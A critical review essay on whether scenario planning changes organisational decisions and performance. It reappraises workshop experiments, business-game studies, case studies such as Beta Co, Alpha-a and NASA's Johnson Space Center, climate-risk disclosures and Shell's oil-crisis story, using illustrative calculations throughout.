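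A board can be flexible without being ready to change strategy, or the reverse. It might keep an option open, such as reserved land, and never use it, or it might drop an old strategy and stake everything on a new one. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) retells two cases that show the difference. A credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron considered scenarios in which it could not rely on Enron for growth. It protected itself by reducing its dependence, and survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. That same year, the delivery company UPS committed itself to a new line of business by buying Mail Boxes Etc., a chain with more than 3,500 shops, after a scenario called "Brave New World" convinced its managers to invest in retail. We don't know what either organization would have done without scenarios.

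### Experts judge real investments three times

The main field evidence on flexibility comes from transport workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran at Washington State's transportation department, a US ocean port and the US Department of Transportation. The invited experts included owners of freight carriers, transport executives and government planners. At the port and in Washington State, they recommended for or against each of 16 possible investments, given the region's needs over the next 30 years, and rated their confidence in each recommendation.

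The experts answered before seeing any scenario, after working with one, and again within a week of the workshop, after comparing all of them. To make each scenario vivid, the researchers gave the experts a 12-page brochure and showed them a fictional newscast set in November 2037.

Average confidence barely changed. At the port it was 81.1 percent before the workshop and 81.4 percent after the experts had seen all the scenarios. In Washington, where a judgment was one expert's answer about one investment, the experts were "highly certain" of 158 of their 343 judgments before the workshop and 157 after it. These figures don't show whether the experts were overconfident, because nobody can yet check whether a recommendation about the next 30 years was right.

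Although the averages stayed steady, 55 percent of the judgments in Washington and 69 percent of those at the port had changed in some way by the third questionnaire. In Washington, 51 judgments fell from the highest level of confidence and 50 rose to it. Five experts who had been highly certain that the state should invest in cargo airports in its western half became less sure or changed their minds, while six became highly certain about the waterways along the Columbia and Snake rivers.

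The scenarios may not have caused all these changes. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and this inconsistency alone would produce much the same pattern, with many individual changes, about as many up as down, and a steady average. The workshops had no control group, so it is unclear how much the answers would have changed without the scenarios.

Recommendations to invest did fall overall in Washington, from 274 to 249 out of 343, or from 80 to 73 percent. The scenarios may have made the experts more selective, but each expert was also asked, as part of the voting procedure, to veto at least one investment as wasteful. That might have made them readier to say no on the questionnaire.

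### Judgments follow the scenario

After working with a single scenario, the experts tended to shift their judgments in favour of investments that suited it. At the port, 288 of 404 judgments had changed by that point. Among the changed judgments, the share that had become more favourable was 63 percent for investments the expert's group had found useful in its scenario, 48 percent for those it had found neither useful nor wasteful, and 31 percent for those it had found wasteful.

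Phadnis and colleagues compare the useful and wasteful investments each with the average for all changed judgments, and report p-values below 0.001 for both. Recalculating from their published counts gives p-values of roughly 0.01. Comparing useful investments directly with wasteful ones gives about 0.0003, so chance is still an unlikely explanation if the judgments are independent.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers used the experts' own votes to decide which investments suited each scenario. Suppose a persuasive railway executive wins a group over to a new rail yard for reasons unrelated to the group's scenario. The group gives the yard a lot of points, so the researchers class it as useful in that scenario. The members' private judgments of the yard also become more favourable, which looks like an effect of the scenario. In a better test, outsiders would rate how well each investment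 fits each scenario before the workshop. The researchers could then check whether the judgments of experts with different scenarios diverged as those ratings predict.

If the effect is real, it has a drawback, because whoever picks the scenarios can influence the recommendations. The questionnaire asked what the agency should do over the next 30 years, not what would suit the assigned scenario. A story about a trade boom doesn't make a boom more likely, so it shouldn't make a terminal look like a better investment unless readers learn something about trade from it. In their 2016 article, Phadnis and colleagues advise planners to check that the scenarios are relevant to the decision. Planners should probably also check which options the scenarios favour, and avoid asking people to vote when they have seen only one scenario.

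### Do confident experts resist scenarios?

The experts were least likely to change the judgments they were surest of. In Washington, they changed 56 percent of all their judgments after the single scenario, compared with 36 percent of those they had rated as highly certain. At the port, the figures were 71 percent and 37 percent.

This could mean that confident people dismiss scenarios that contradict their views, as Phadnis and colleagues suggest. They also mention another possible explanation. If someone is already certain that the agency should invest, their confidence can only stay the same or fall.

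The most certain judgments may have changed less often simply because the scale left them no room to become more certain. In Washington, 73 percent of the less certain judgments changed. If half of those changes were towards greater certainty, and experts at the top of the scale could not make them, we would expect about 36 percent of the top judgments to change, and that is how many did. The same calculation for the port predicts 38 percent, and the actual figure was 37. This calculation is rough, because the true split may not have been even, but the results give little reason to think that confident experts are especially stubborn. A scale with more room at the top, or a question about how much money the agency should spend, would test this better.

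### More flexible choices at the federal workshop

At the US Department of Transportation, 27 experts considered 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings, ocean ports and highway corridors. They chose one of four funding approaches for each type before the workshop and again after seeing all the scenarios, which gave 351 pairs of choices.

| Funding approach | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
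| 1. Fund and build specific projects now (least flexible) | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| 2. An intermediate approach | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 3. Give money to regions without naming projects | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| 4. Give money to the type of infrastructure as a whole (most flexible) | 7.4% | 11.4% |

The average expert chose the least flexible approach for 8.5 of the 13 types beforehand and 6.5 afterwards. This change is modest, but it would matter if it carried over into a national budget.

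The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result. Phadnis and colleagues treated the choices as independent, although each expert made 13 of them. If each expert's choices correlate at 0.2 with one another, the effective number of choices shrinks by a factor of 1 + 12 × 0.2 = 3.4, from 351 to about 103. The p-value for the fall in the least flexible approach then rises from about 0.00005 to about 0.03. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.13, no longer statistically significant.

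These corrections may be too harsh, because the same people answered both times, and comparing each person with themselves removes some of the noise. The natural test would count how many of each expert's 13 answers changed, but the published totals do not show this. The least flexible approach lost 53 choices. That could happen if four experts abandoned it for all 13 types and the other 23 changed nothing (52 choices), or if all 27 experts abandoned it for two types each (54 choices). The second case would be much better evidence that scenarios affect people in general.

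The experts may also have shifted because they wanted to please the researchers. They had read in the questionnaire that the four approaches differed in flexibility, and had just spent a day hearing how uncertain the future was, so they could easily guess which answers a scenario planner would welcome. The researchers promised them anonymity, which reduces the pressure to please but doesn't stop people from guessing the preferred answers.

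The experts were not accountable for their recommendations either, as Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge. A planner who gives a region money without naming projects may later have to explain to a mayor why a promised bridge was not built, but the experts were only answering a questionnaire. The researchers also note that they tested a single use of scenarios, whereas companies like Shell use them continually. Repeated use could strengthen the effect, or managers could get used to the exercise and stop taking it seriously.

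The published paper reports experimental tests from three of the wider project's six workshops. Caplice and Phadnis (2013) list all six in *Project NCHRP 20-83(1) Final Report*. The other three may have been unsuitable for testing, but the finding about flexibility comes from one workshop, so repeating the federal task with a new group of experts would have been valuable.

The experts still picked the least flexible approach in half of their final choices. Phadnis and colleagues sensibly suggest that they may have thought some projects were so urgent that keeping options open would be a mistake in any future. In 2009 the American Society of Civil Engineers had graded the country's roads and transit as poor and its bridges and rail as mediocre.

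### When flexibility is worth its cost

Ports have good reason to want flexibility. Caplice and Phadnis recall that in April 1956 the ship *Ideal-X* carried 58 metal containers from Newark to Houston in a small experiment meant to relieve crowded highways. Few people then could have foreseen that containers would transform world trade and lead to enormous investments in ports. A port that had just spent all its money on sheds for loose cargo would have been poorly prepared for the change.

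But flexibility has a price. Suppose that the imaginary port's whole terminal costs $1,000 million if the board builds it now. One berth costs $600 million, and adding the rest later costs another $550 million, because the builders have to come back. If trade grows, a complete terminal earns $1,600 million over its life, minus $50 million if the port has to turn ships away while it expands. If trade stays flat, one berth can handle all of it, and the port earns $700 million either way. With all amounts in today's money, the profits in millions of dollars are:

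| Plan | Trade grows | Trade stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Build the whole terminal now | +600 | −300 |
| Build one berth, expand if trade grows | +400 | +100 |

Compared with building the whole terminal, building in stages earns the port $200 million less if trade grows and $400 million more if trade stays flat. The staged plan is therefore better on average unless the chance of growth exceeds two-thirds. At a 50 percent chance, the staged plan earns $250 million on average and the whole terminal $150 million. At 80 percent, the whole terminal earns $420 million and the staged plan $340 million. If the directors had good grounds for the 80 percent estimate and a scenario workshop persuaded them to build in stages anyway, the workshop would have cost the port $80 million on average.

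So a shift towards flexible options, like the one at the federal workshop, isn't necessarily an improvement. To judge it, we would need to know what those options cost and how uncertain the demand for border crossings or highways was.

The example also leaves out the rival port. Chermack and colleagues describe work by Han Smit and Thras Moraitis, who combine scenarios with financial models to value plans such as the staged expansion of an airport. Smit and Moraitis point out that waiting keeps options open but gives up the chance to discourage competitors by committing early. Suppose that building the whole terminal at once would make the rival up the coast cancel its own expansion and raise the port's chance of growth from 50 to 70 percent. The whole terminal would then earn $330 million on average, more than the $250 million from building in stages. The plan works because it is inflexible,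 which shows the rival that the port won't back out.

The staged plan is also worth less if the board doesn't follow it. Suppose one berth alone would earn $800 million in a growing market. If trade grew and the board never built the second stage, the port's profit would be $200 million instead of $400 million. At a 50 percent chance of growth, the plan's average profit would fall to $150 million, the same as for the whole terminal, so the board would have gained nothing by building in stages. An organization needs to notice that conditions have changed and be willing to act, and a long run of success can make that harder.

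### Why success breeds persistence

Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, studied 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms in the United States for five years before and five years after deregulation, which came in 1978 for airlines and 1980 for trucking. They measured persistence by how steady each company kept a set of operating figures, such as marketing costs per mile or average trip length.

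Companies that had outperformed their competitors before deregulation changed less after it. Among the airlines, a company whose past performance was one standard deviation higher was 0.83 standard deviations more persistent, after adjustments for size, mix of business and a change of chief executive. Among trucking firms, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations.

Audia and colleagues also conclude that persistence hurt performance, but their archival evidence for this is weak. They measured the change in performance as a company's performance after deregulation minus its performance before. Companies that have had unusually good years tend to fall back towards the average whatever they do. These companies were also more persistent, so persistence would be associated with decline even if it did no harm. The analysis of the decline did not adjust for past performance. Adjusting for past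 performance alone, using the published correlations, shrinks the link between persistence and decline to about −0.27 for the airlines and almost to zero for the trucking firms.

The accompanying experiment is more informative about causes. Audia and colleagues had 168 final-year students each run an imaginary mobile phone company for 13 simulated years. They randomly gave them different amounts of advice at the start, so that some did well and others badly. The students therefore built their own track records, although the outline by Derbyshire and colleagues suggests they were simply shown one. For eight years, the way to grow was to expand the sales force and advertising quickly. Then the government opened the regional markets to competition and growth slowed. Price cuts and alliances now worked better, and the old strategy reduced profits.

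The more successful players had been, the more they kept expanding advertising and the sales force, with a standardized effect of 0.40. The successful groups had received detailed suggestions in favour of the old strategy, so part of this effect may come from trust in that advice rather than from their past success.

Complacency doesn't fully explain the persistence. Successful players were more satisfied, but they also set higher goals and felt more capable of reaching them. Those with higher goals persisted more (a correlation of 0.50), perhaps because they were trying hard with the wrong method. A port director determined to win another million containers may spend even more entertaining shipping lines that have already decided to leave.

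Players could also buy information from industry executives who had either criticized or supported the character they played. Successful players bought less from the critics. Audia and colleagues therefore recommend that successful managers seek out critics, which would be much cheaper than a scenario exercise. The evidence for this remedy is weak, though, because the simple correlation between consulting critics and persisting was only −0.11, which is not statistically significant.

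After the game, Audia and colleagues asked players whether the regulator had recently made decisions that affected the whole industry. Most players had noticed, but their answers did not correlate with persistence. Audia and colleagues mention this only in passing, but it is perhaps their most useful result for scenario planners. Knowing that the world has changed is apparently not enough to make people change their strategy. If so, a workshop that only convinces the port's directors that shipping could change will do little to change what they do.

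Other managers stick with a losing strategy partly because they don't want to admit a mistake, a pattern Barry Staw and others studied in research on escalation of commitment. Imagining new futures might help a director who thinks the old strategy still works, but it is less likely to help one who is protecting a reputation. Wright and colleagues observe that top teams under stress can also bolster a failing strategy, put off the decision or pass it to someone else.

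### Believing in a new strategy

Healey and Hodgkinson used their multi-round business game to test whether scenarios can overcome strategic persistence. Players who did a scenario exercise, imagining different futures for the industry, were more likely to switch to the winning strategy.

The scenarios worked indirectly, by making players believe more strongly in a new strategy. This fits with the earlier experiment, in which noticing the change did not help. Players need a new strategy they believe in as well as a reason to abandon the old one. At the port, a director may accept that the big ships are leaving and still vote to try to attract them, because nothing else seems likely to work. Working through a scenario in which the port makes good money from small feeder ships could make that business seem like a real alternative.

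The evidence that belief in a new strategy leads players to switch is weaker than the evidence that scenario exercises do, because researchers can assign players to an exercise but cannot assign them a belief. Players who were already leaning towards a new strategy for some other reason might both have said they believed in it and switched to it. Researchers could test the role of belief directly by giving some players convincing information about a new strategy without any scenarios. If belief leads to switching, those players should switch too.

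Scenarios helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy, which is disappointing because success is one of the main reasons people persist with a strategy. Chermack and colleagues report, for instance, that leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center who expected their dominance of human spaceflight to continue rejected externally focused scenarios in 2006.

Successful players may have been rational even though the effect on them was weaker. Suppose Marta has had mixed results and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her old strategy is still the best, while Jon has done very well and puts the chance at 90 percent. A scenario exercise gives both of them the same reasons for doubt, enough to divide the odds by three. Marta's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, or 25 percent, so she switches. Jon's fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent, so he doesn't. He has learned as much from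 the exercise as she has, but his record gives him more reason to stay. If the world really has changed, he will lose money, and it would take several rounds of bad results or a much stronger argument to change his mind.

The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a board can't learn from it how many more people would switch. The study also can't show whether scenarios help people judge when to switch, because the game always rewarded switching.

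The value of being readier to change strategy depends on how often conditions change. Suppose switching gains a company $10 million if its market has changed and loses it $10 million if it has not. If an exercise makes managers 20 percentage points more likely to switch in both cases, it pays off only when the chance of a changed market is above 50 percent. If it makes them 20 points more likely to switch in a changed market but only 5 points more likely in an unchanged one, it pays off whenever that chance is above 20 percent. A good exercise should therefore help managers tell whether the market has changed.

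Researchers could measure this with a small change to the game. The market would change halfway through in one version and stay the same in the other, with equally worrying news in both. Before the midpoint, a third of the players would work through scenarios, a third would read a critic's report on their strategy, and the rest would discuss the company's results. Detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share of players who switch strategy would take about 97 players in each of the six groups, or about 580 in all. If the scenario players switched more often in both versions, the exercise would only have made them keener on change.

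## Why organizations act on scenarios or set them aside

Managers can't change strategy as quickly as players in a business game, because they need money, authority and the agreement of colleagues, some of whom may lose their jobs. Many organizations never apply the lessons of their scenarios to their decisions, according to *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025). Almost all the evidence on why comes from case studies. In some, managers saw the danger clearly but did nothing, because they had no alternative they trusted or because the person in charge didn't want one.

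### Seeing the danger and staying put

Hodgkinson and Wright held their failed exercise at Beta Co, which depended on one main product. Wright and colleagues reprint comments from interviews held beforehand, in which some managers contradicted themselves. One called diversification "crucial now" but thought the business would probably still be fine in ten years without it. Another feared the company would be gone in ten years, then said the decision belonged to the board.

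The exercise gave the managers more to worry about, because it brought out several new technologies that they already thought were certain to come and would eventually replace their product. They devised alternative strategies, but none worked in every scenario, so the company carried on as before.

Wright and colleagues explain this with Janis and Mann's theory of decisions under stress. In the theory, a person's reaction to a threat depends on the answers to four questions, taken in order. Suppose that the imaginary port's directors are wondering whether to keep courting the big shipping lines:

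1. Is it risky to carry on? If not, they carry on and feel little stress.
2. Is it risky to change? If not, they change, again with little stress.
3. Is there any hope of finding something better? If not, they avoid the decision. They put it off, pass it to somebody else, or talk up the present strategy, which Janis and Mann call bolstering.
4. Is there time to look for it? If not, they panic. If there is, they search carefully.

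A scenario exercise makes people more likely to answer "yes" to the first question, but whether that helps depends largely on the answer to the third. At Beta Co that answer was no, and Wright and colleagues say the exercise made a painful situation worse. In *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, O'Keefe and Wright add that the chief executive had a strong need for control, and that the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future.

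The managers may have expected too much of an alternative. A strategy that fails in one scenario out of four isn't robust, but it could still be better than keeping a product that new technology will replace in all four. They might have found an alternative worth choosing if they had compared each one with the present strategy instead of asking whether it worked in every scenario.

They may also have chosen correctly. If every alternative was worse, selling the old product for another ten years was the best plan available, however unhappy it made them. Wright and colleagues count an exercise as a success when it leads to a willing change of strategy, so their standard would count this one as a failure even if the team was right to keep its strategy.

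### A whisky bottler changes its business

The successful case is CBC Co, which blended and bottled whisky in Glasgow as part of a privately owned drinks group. Its managers wanted to bottle 25 percent more. In the first workshop they discussed what they had said in interviews, in the second an outsider questioned their assumptions, and in the third they built scenarios.

CBC's managers had thought of flexibility as their great strength, because customers could order at short notice. In the workshops they worked out that this meant keeping and paying for large stocks of empty bottles, labels and caps, and scrapping the production schedule whenever a customer changed an order. Customers and suppliers had passed their risks on to CBC, which charged little for carrying them. One manager said that the idea of creating value for customers had "blown away" ten years of experience.

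The managers proposed that CBC should run the supply chain for the whole group. Eighteen months later, a director confirmed that CBC had taken on this role. Most studies don't trace the effects of scenarios this far, but Wright and colleagues give no figures for profits or costs, so we don't know whether the new role was profitable.

Why did CBC act when Beta Co did not? Wright and colleagues sorted remarks from the interviews at both companies into categories based on the theory. The main differences were:

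| What the remark suggested | Beta Co | CBC Co |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the strategy is not a serious risk | 0% | 40% |
| Changing the strategy is a serious risk | 10% | 0% |
| There is no realistic hope of a better one | 16% | 1% |
| Putting the decision off | 16% | 2% |
| Passing it to somebody else | 6% | 7% |
| Talking up the present strategy | 11% | 4% |

The three kinds of avoidance made up 33 percent of the remarks at Beta Co and 13 percent at CBC. Wright and colleagues think practitioners should expect a typical exercise to fail with a team that talks like Beta Co's.

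The categories are less reliable than the percentages make them look. CBC's 13 percent comes from about 11 remarks. One remark counted as talking up the present strategy is a manager's complaint that CBC will never be especially profitable. Wright and colleagues point out that when CBC's managers were counted as passing the decision on, they may have been right that the parent company made the big decisions. The same could be true of the managers at Beta Co who pointed to their board.

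The case also doesn't fit the theory well. Wright and colleagues say the best time for scenarios is after managers have recognized a serious threat but before they start avoiding it. CBC's managers mostly hadn't recognized one. They were comfortable, and the workshops unsettled them. If CBC is typical, the best time may be earlier, while the team can still cope with bad news.

### Directors who agreed with one another and did nothing

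O'Keefe and Wright describe a subsidiary, which they call Alpha-a, that made electronic units to control specialized engines. In January 2005 its parent company planned to raise more than $34 million to expand production from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000, the largest investment in its history. The prospectus forecast that Alpha-a would supply 87 percent of the world market. Most of the data in the prospectus came from Alpha-a's biggest customer, which changed its forecast of demand seven times in seven months.

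In August the researchers began an exercise to help the directors decide how far to expand. They interviewed six directors in private, and all but the chief executive described the plan as risky. The researchers then put the quotations, without names, in a 22-page report and circulated it, so each director who had doubts could see that others had them too.

Four of the six directors, including the chief executive, dropped out of the scenario exercise. The strategy director and the chief technology officer stayed and helped to write four scenarios, in which the expansion looked fragile and other options did better. By January 2006 the strategy director had left the company, and the technology officer had in effect been demoted.

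The biggest customer later refused to sign a contract, and for a time wanted no more units. Alpha-a halted the expansion and lost about $7 million in equipment deposits, and the chief executive resigned.

The scenarios would not necessarily have saved the $7 million, because the team built them around economic growth and European laws on high-technology manufacturing rather than the loss of the customer. The finance director had named that danger in an interview before anybody wrote a scenario, complaining of "an over reliance on one customer". The directors had enough foresight to act but no safe way to do so.

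O'Keefe and Wright infer that the directors withdrew because going further would have reopened the decisions to expand and to sell a profitable sister company to pay for the expansion. A reorganization was also coming, and some directors feared for their jobs. The researchers don't report asking the directors why they left. If they are right, stress is only part of the explanation. A better option may help directors who are avoiding a painful choice, but it won't provide the protection needed by those who expect to be sacked for speaking.

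The case also weakens the claim that interviews can identify unreceptive teams in advance. Wright, who worked on both studies, asked the same seven questions as at Beta Co, and the transcripts showed plenty of avoidance. Yet he and O'Keefe write that they have "no clear answer" to whether they could have predicted the stall. They think they should perhaps have withheld the quotations and gone straight to building scenarios.

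Even a fairly good warning sign would produce many false alarms. O'Keefe and Wright call the stall exceptional in their experience, so suppose that 10 exercises in 100 fail, and that the signs appear in 80 percent of the teams that will fail and 20 percent of those that will succeed. A consultant who called off every exercise with the signs would avoid 8 failures but cancel 18 successes. When the signs appear, it would make more sense to talk privately with the chief executive before going on.

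### Rejected at NASA, then partly adopted

Leaders can also openly reject scenarios. González and Heracleous (2026), as summarized by Chermack and colleagues, studied NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. The planning office chose a team from outside the leadership, and the team described three possible futures for the center. In the most unfamiliar one, the center would become an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners.

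Many of the leaders thought that commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At their retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios that looked outward and wrote their own, organized as usual around destinations in space. (They were wrong about commercial spaceflight. A private company began flying astronauts for NASA in 2020.)

According to González and Heracleous, discussions at the retreat and afterwards began to take up the idea of the integrator. The center went on to form alliances with outside partners, appoint a chief technologist and start programmes to encourage innovation. Staff also adopted words from the scenarios.

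González spent more than three decades at NASA, and the study draws on his experience there. He could hear how colleagues talked about the scenarios years later, which no outside researcher could reconstruct from minutes. But he was not neutral. He signed a post on the *JSC Advanced Planning Office Blog* as deputy of the office that produced the scenarios. Someone in that position will notice when a colleague says "integrator" but may miss a partnership that had nothing to do with the word.

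The partnerships may have had other causes. The same post describes uncertainty at NASA after the President had just set it new destinations, an asteroid by about 2025 and Mars by about 2035. Private companies were also becoming better partners, and Johnson might have worked with them anyway once they had rockets to offer.

The staff's use of the scenario team's vocabulary is the best evidence of influence, because they are unlikely to have picked it up by chance. It shows that they remembered the exercise, but not that the exercise changed a decision. Evidence of a changed decision could come from dated documents in which someone cites the scenarios to argue for a particular alliance. Researchers could also compare Johnson with NASA's other centers, which dealt with the same presidents and private companies. If those centers formed similar partnerships at about the same time, the scenarios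 probably made little difference.

NASA as a whole doesn't seem to have made scenario planning a habit. In 2021, its outside safety panel was still urging it to develop a twenty-year vision with alternative scenarios (NASA, 2023). This is only weak evidence about Johnson Space Center, one of several NASA centers.

### Scenarios written for investors

Many companies now produce scenarios because of reporting rules, and can do so without arguing about them as the leaders at Johnson did. Wade and colleagues (2026) read the public climate reports of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. According to Chermack and colleagues' summary of the results, most of the companies gave little detail on how they had built or used their scenarios, and only some could point to a definite change in their investments, business model or handling of risk.

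The rules let companies choose their own methods, and *Climate scenarios*, published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, notes that companies also define "short", "medium" and "long term" for themselves. A company can therefore pick futures in which it looks healthy. Wade and colleagues add that companies often hire consultants to do the work. The managers who approve next year's budget may then take no part in writing the scenarios and learn nothing from them.

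The study measured how often companies said scenarios influenced their decisions, which may differ from how often scenarios did. A mining company might drop a project because of its scenarios and keep quiet to avoid informing competitors. Another might credit its scenarios with a solar farm it had planned for years. The first kind of error understates the influence of scenarios and the second overstates it, and nobody knows which is larger.

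The consultancy ERM reviewed early Australian climate reports and found a similar gap. Accounting Times' *Early climate disclosures lack quantification and strategy, analysis finds* quotes ERM as saying that companies disclose large financial risks but spend almost nothing on them. ERM sells advice to such companies, though it also said that gaps were to be expected in a first round and that boards had become better at overseeing climate risk.

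Spending little can be the right decision. Suppose a company faces a 20 percent chance of losing $100 million in 24 years. If it could earn 8 percent a year on its money elsewhere, that loss is equivalent to about $16 million today, and a 20 percent chance of it to about $3 million. The company could truthfully report a risk of $100 million and be right to spend no more than $3 million on preventing it. A good report would show this calculation so that investors could tell whether the company had weighed the risk or merely listed it.

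Potter's *Beyond Disclosure* asks whether investors care how a company uses its scenarios or only that it has some. If they only want to see that scenarios exist, a company can satisfy them with the cheapest set it can produce.

### When managers look too far ahead

Acting on scenarios too eagerly might also do harm. *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* (MacKay and colleagues, 2012) uses "hyperopia", the medical word for long-sightedness, to describe leaders who see the distant future clearly but the present poorly.

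Researchers spent 18 months with "Defenserve", a British company that provided engineering services to the armed forces under contracts of 10 to 15 years. Its top managers used scenarios extensively and talked fluently about futures 5 to 50 years away. They knew much less about the site they were running, which had about 1,200 employees. Over the previous decade, more than 80 percent of the company's strategic initiatives had failed. Staffing costs were an estimated 25 percent over budget, and the workforce had grown tired of plans that kept changing. When the government cut defence spending in 2010, the managers looked for new long-term contracts and paid little attention to how the cuts would affect their existing work.

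Scenarios could plausibly contribute to this by taking time away from current problems. A management team that spends a day on 2050 has one less day to find out why this year's project is late. The work is also more pleasant, because nobody can complain yet about how things turned out.

But the company had plenty of other problems. Half of the top managers came from the armed forces and were used to giving orders, and the team as a whole avoided the workforce. For years a generous customer had covered the cost of their mistakes. MacKay and colleagues say they can't tell whether scenarios made the managers long-sighted or long-sighted managers liked scenarios. It is also unclear whether the managers used scenarios in the usual sense, since they mostly talked about futures they wanted.

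The paper's historical example arguably supports the opposite conclusion. British Aluminium, whose directors had close ties to government, signed a power contract for a new smelter based on optimistic forecasts for a nuclear power station. The station opened late, leaving the company with crippling power costs, and the smelter closed after ten years. MacKay and colleagues count this as long-sightedness too, but they describe no formal scenario exercise at the company. A single scenario in which the station opened late might have led the directors to ask for a better contract.

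### Which conditions matter

Four of the cases are detailed enough to compare:

| Case | Did managers see a serious threat beforehand? | Did the exercise offer a better option? | Did the leaders back the result? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Co | Yes | No | No | Kept its strategy |
| CBC Co | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | Took on a new role |
| Alpha-a | Yes, except the chief executive | Yes | No | Pressed on until the customer withdrew |
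| Johnson Space Center | Mostly not | Perhaps | Not in 2006 | Some of the ideas returned later |

Having a better option seems to help organizations act on scenarios, but Alpha-a had one and ignored it. Support from leaders matches the outcomes best, and Frith and Tapinos also include it among their eight helpful conditions.

With so few cases, a match like this can easily be luck. Suppose none of the eight conditions made a difference, and each was present in half of all organizations, independently of the others. If we count Johnson's rejection in 2006 as a failure, a given condition would match all four outcomes one time in 16. At least one of the eight would do so about 40 percent of the time.

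Leaders' support may also depend on what the scenarios recommend. At CBC, the managers concluded that their own unit should take charge of supply for the whole group, which must have been easy for them to accept. At Alpha-a, the scenarios counted against the chief executive's main project. At Johnson, they suggested that the center should share the work that had made it famous. Perhaps organizations act on scenarios when the people in charge gain from the conclusions. If so, practitioners can't secure leaders' support by having the chief executive open the workshop, and a company's decision to act on its scenarios is weak evidence that they were good.

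Case studies are better at disproving general claims than at establishing them. Alpha-a shows that a majority of doubters on a board doesn't guarantee a change of strategy, even when each doubter knows about the others. But stories like CBC's, however many there are, can't show that leaders' support determines whether organizations act on scenarios unless someone also studies exercises that leaders supported but that had no effect.

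Consultants could test some of the practical advice by experiment. For example, they could randomize whether a team sees the interview quotations before or after it writes its scenarios, which would test O'Keefe and Wright's second thoughts about Alpha-a. But if circulating the quotations afterward reduced the share of exercises that stall from 10 to 5 percent, they would need about 435 exercises in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would get an answer much sooner by counting how many managers attend the next workshop.

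## Do firms that use scenarios perform better?

Some studies have found higher profits at companies that use scenarios or prepare carefully for the future, but none has shown that scenarios caused the difference. Scenario planning owes its reputation largely to Shell.

### Shell and the oil crisis

In October 1973 Arab oil producers began cutting output, and within about three months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. In two 1985 Harvard Business Review articles, Pierre Wack described how his planning team at Shell had prepared the company's managers for such a shock. According to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, an unsigned online introduction, Wack thought the scenarios had given executives "prepared minds", so they recognized the crisis when it came and responded faster than their competitors. The introduction also repeats a popular claim that Shell then rose from seventh to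 second among the big oil companies, but notes that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the cause.

Shell's senior managers saw the scenarios before the crisis. It is harder to show that the scenarios changed their decisions, and harder still to show that those decisions made money.

The rise in the rankings is poor evidence for either. Oil-producing countries took over many foreign companies' fields in the 1970s, and some companies lost more than others. Kuwait, for example, took over the fields of BP and Gulf in 1975. Shell lost fields too, but a company that lost less than its rivals could climb the rankings without making better decisions. Luck could also have contributed. If chance alone had reordered the seven companies, the one that started last would have finished in the top two 29 percent of the time. Real rankings change more slowly, so Shell's rise is more surprising than that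 figure suggests. But people chose to study Shell because it had risen.

The best-known accounts also come from the planners themselves. Arie de Geus, another Shell planner, published an influential article in 1988 presenting scenarios as a way to speed up the company's learning. *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested* (Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinos, 2019) describes de Geus as equating that learning with strategic advantage. But evidence is needed to show that learning produces an advantage.

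Historians could check Wack's account against dated investment papers. It would be much more convincing if Shell cancelled refineries and tankers sooner than its rivals, and if its managers cited the scenarios when proposing the cancellations. It would also help to look at Shell's whole record, because anyone who studies fifty years of scenario work can pick a year when it seemed to work. That record also includes 1995, when a consumer boycott took Shell by surprise and forced it to drop a plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic.

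### What an anecdote can show

The stories of UPS and the credit union that survived Enron have similar weaknesses. Phadnis and colleagues, who retell both, call them anecdotal.

The scenario story about UPS ends with UPS buying Mail Boxes Etc. If the story is accurate, it shows that a scenario can lead a company to spend a lot of money, although many exercises lead to nothing. But we can't tell from it whether the shops earned back their price, or whether UPS would have bought them anyway to reach more small customers.

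We know that the credit union survived. But even without scenarios, a cautious manager might have worried about relying on a single company, and we hear about this credit union because it survived.

Because of that selection, the story provides almost no evidence that scenarios help. Suppose ten credit unions each depended on one company, all ten held scenario exercises, and all ten companies later collapsed. If scenarios did nothing and each credit union had a 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance of at least one survivor would be 99.9 percent. If scenarios raised each one's chance to 70 percent, the chance of at least one survivor would be 99.999 percent. Either way, we would almost certainly hear a success story. Even if we counted all ten and found seven survivors, that result would be only about 2.3 times as likely if scenarios helped as if they did nothing.

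### Comparing users with non-users

A proper comparison needs many companies and a consistent way to measure what they do. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the study found that scenario planning correlated with faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. They add that the design can't rule out reverse causality, meaning that stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. For example, a consultancy with plenty of work can probably spare its partners for two days more easily than one that is struggling to pay its staff.

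Water companies are poorly suited to this kind of study. England and Wales had only about two dozen, each a local monopoly whose profits depended partly on the price limits its regulator set. Even if exactly half had used scenarios, the users' average profits would have had to be more than one standard deviation higher for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

IT consultancies are more numerous, but they open and close more often, so surveys of them are prone to survivorship bias because failed firms don't respond. Suppose scenarios made consultancies bolder, and that of 100 users, 30 failed and lost 20 percent of their capital while the other 70 earned 14 percent. Suppose also that of 100 non-users, 10 failed with the same loss and the other 90 earned 10 percent. A survey of the survivors would show users ahead by four percentage points, but with the failures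 included, users would have earned 3.8 percent on average and non-users 7 percent.

Management quality could also explain the correlation, because a chief executive who is curious about the future may also hire well and watch costs closely.

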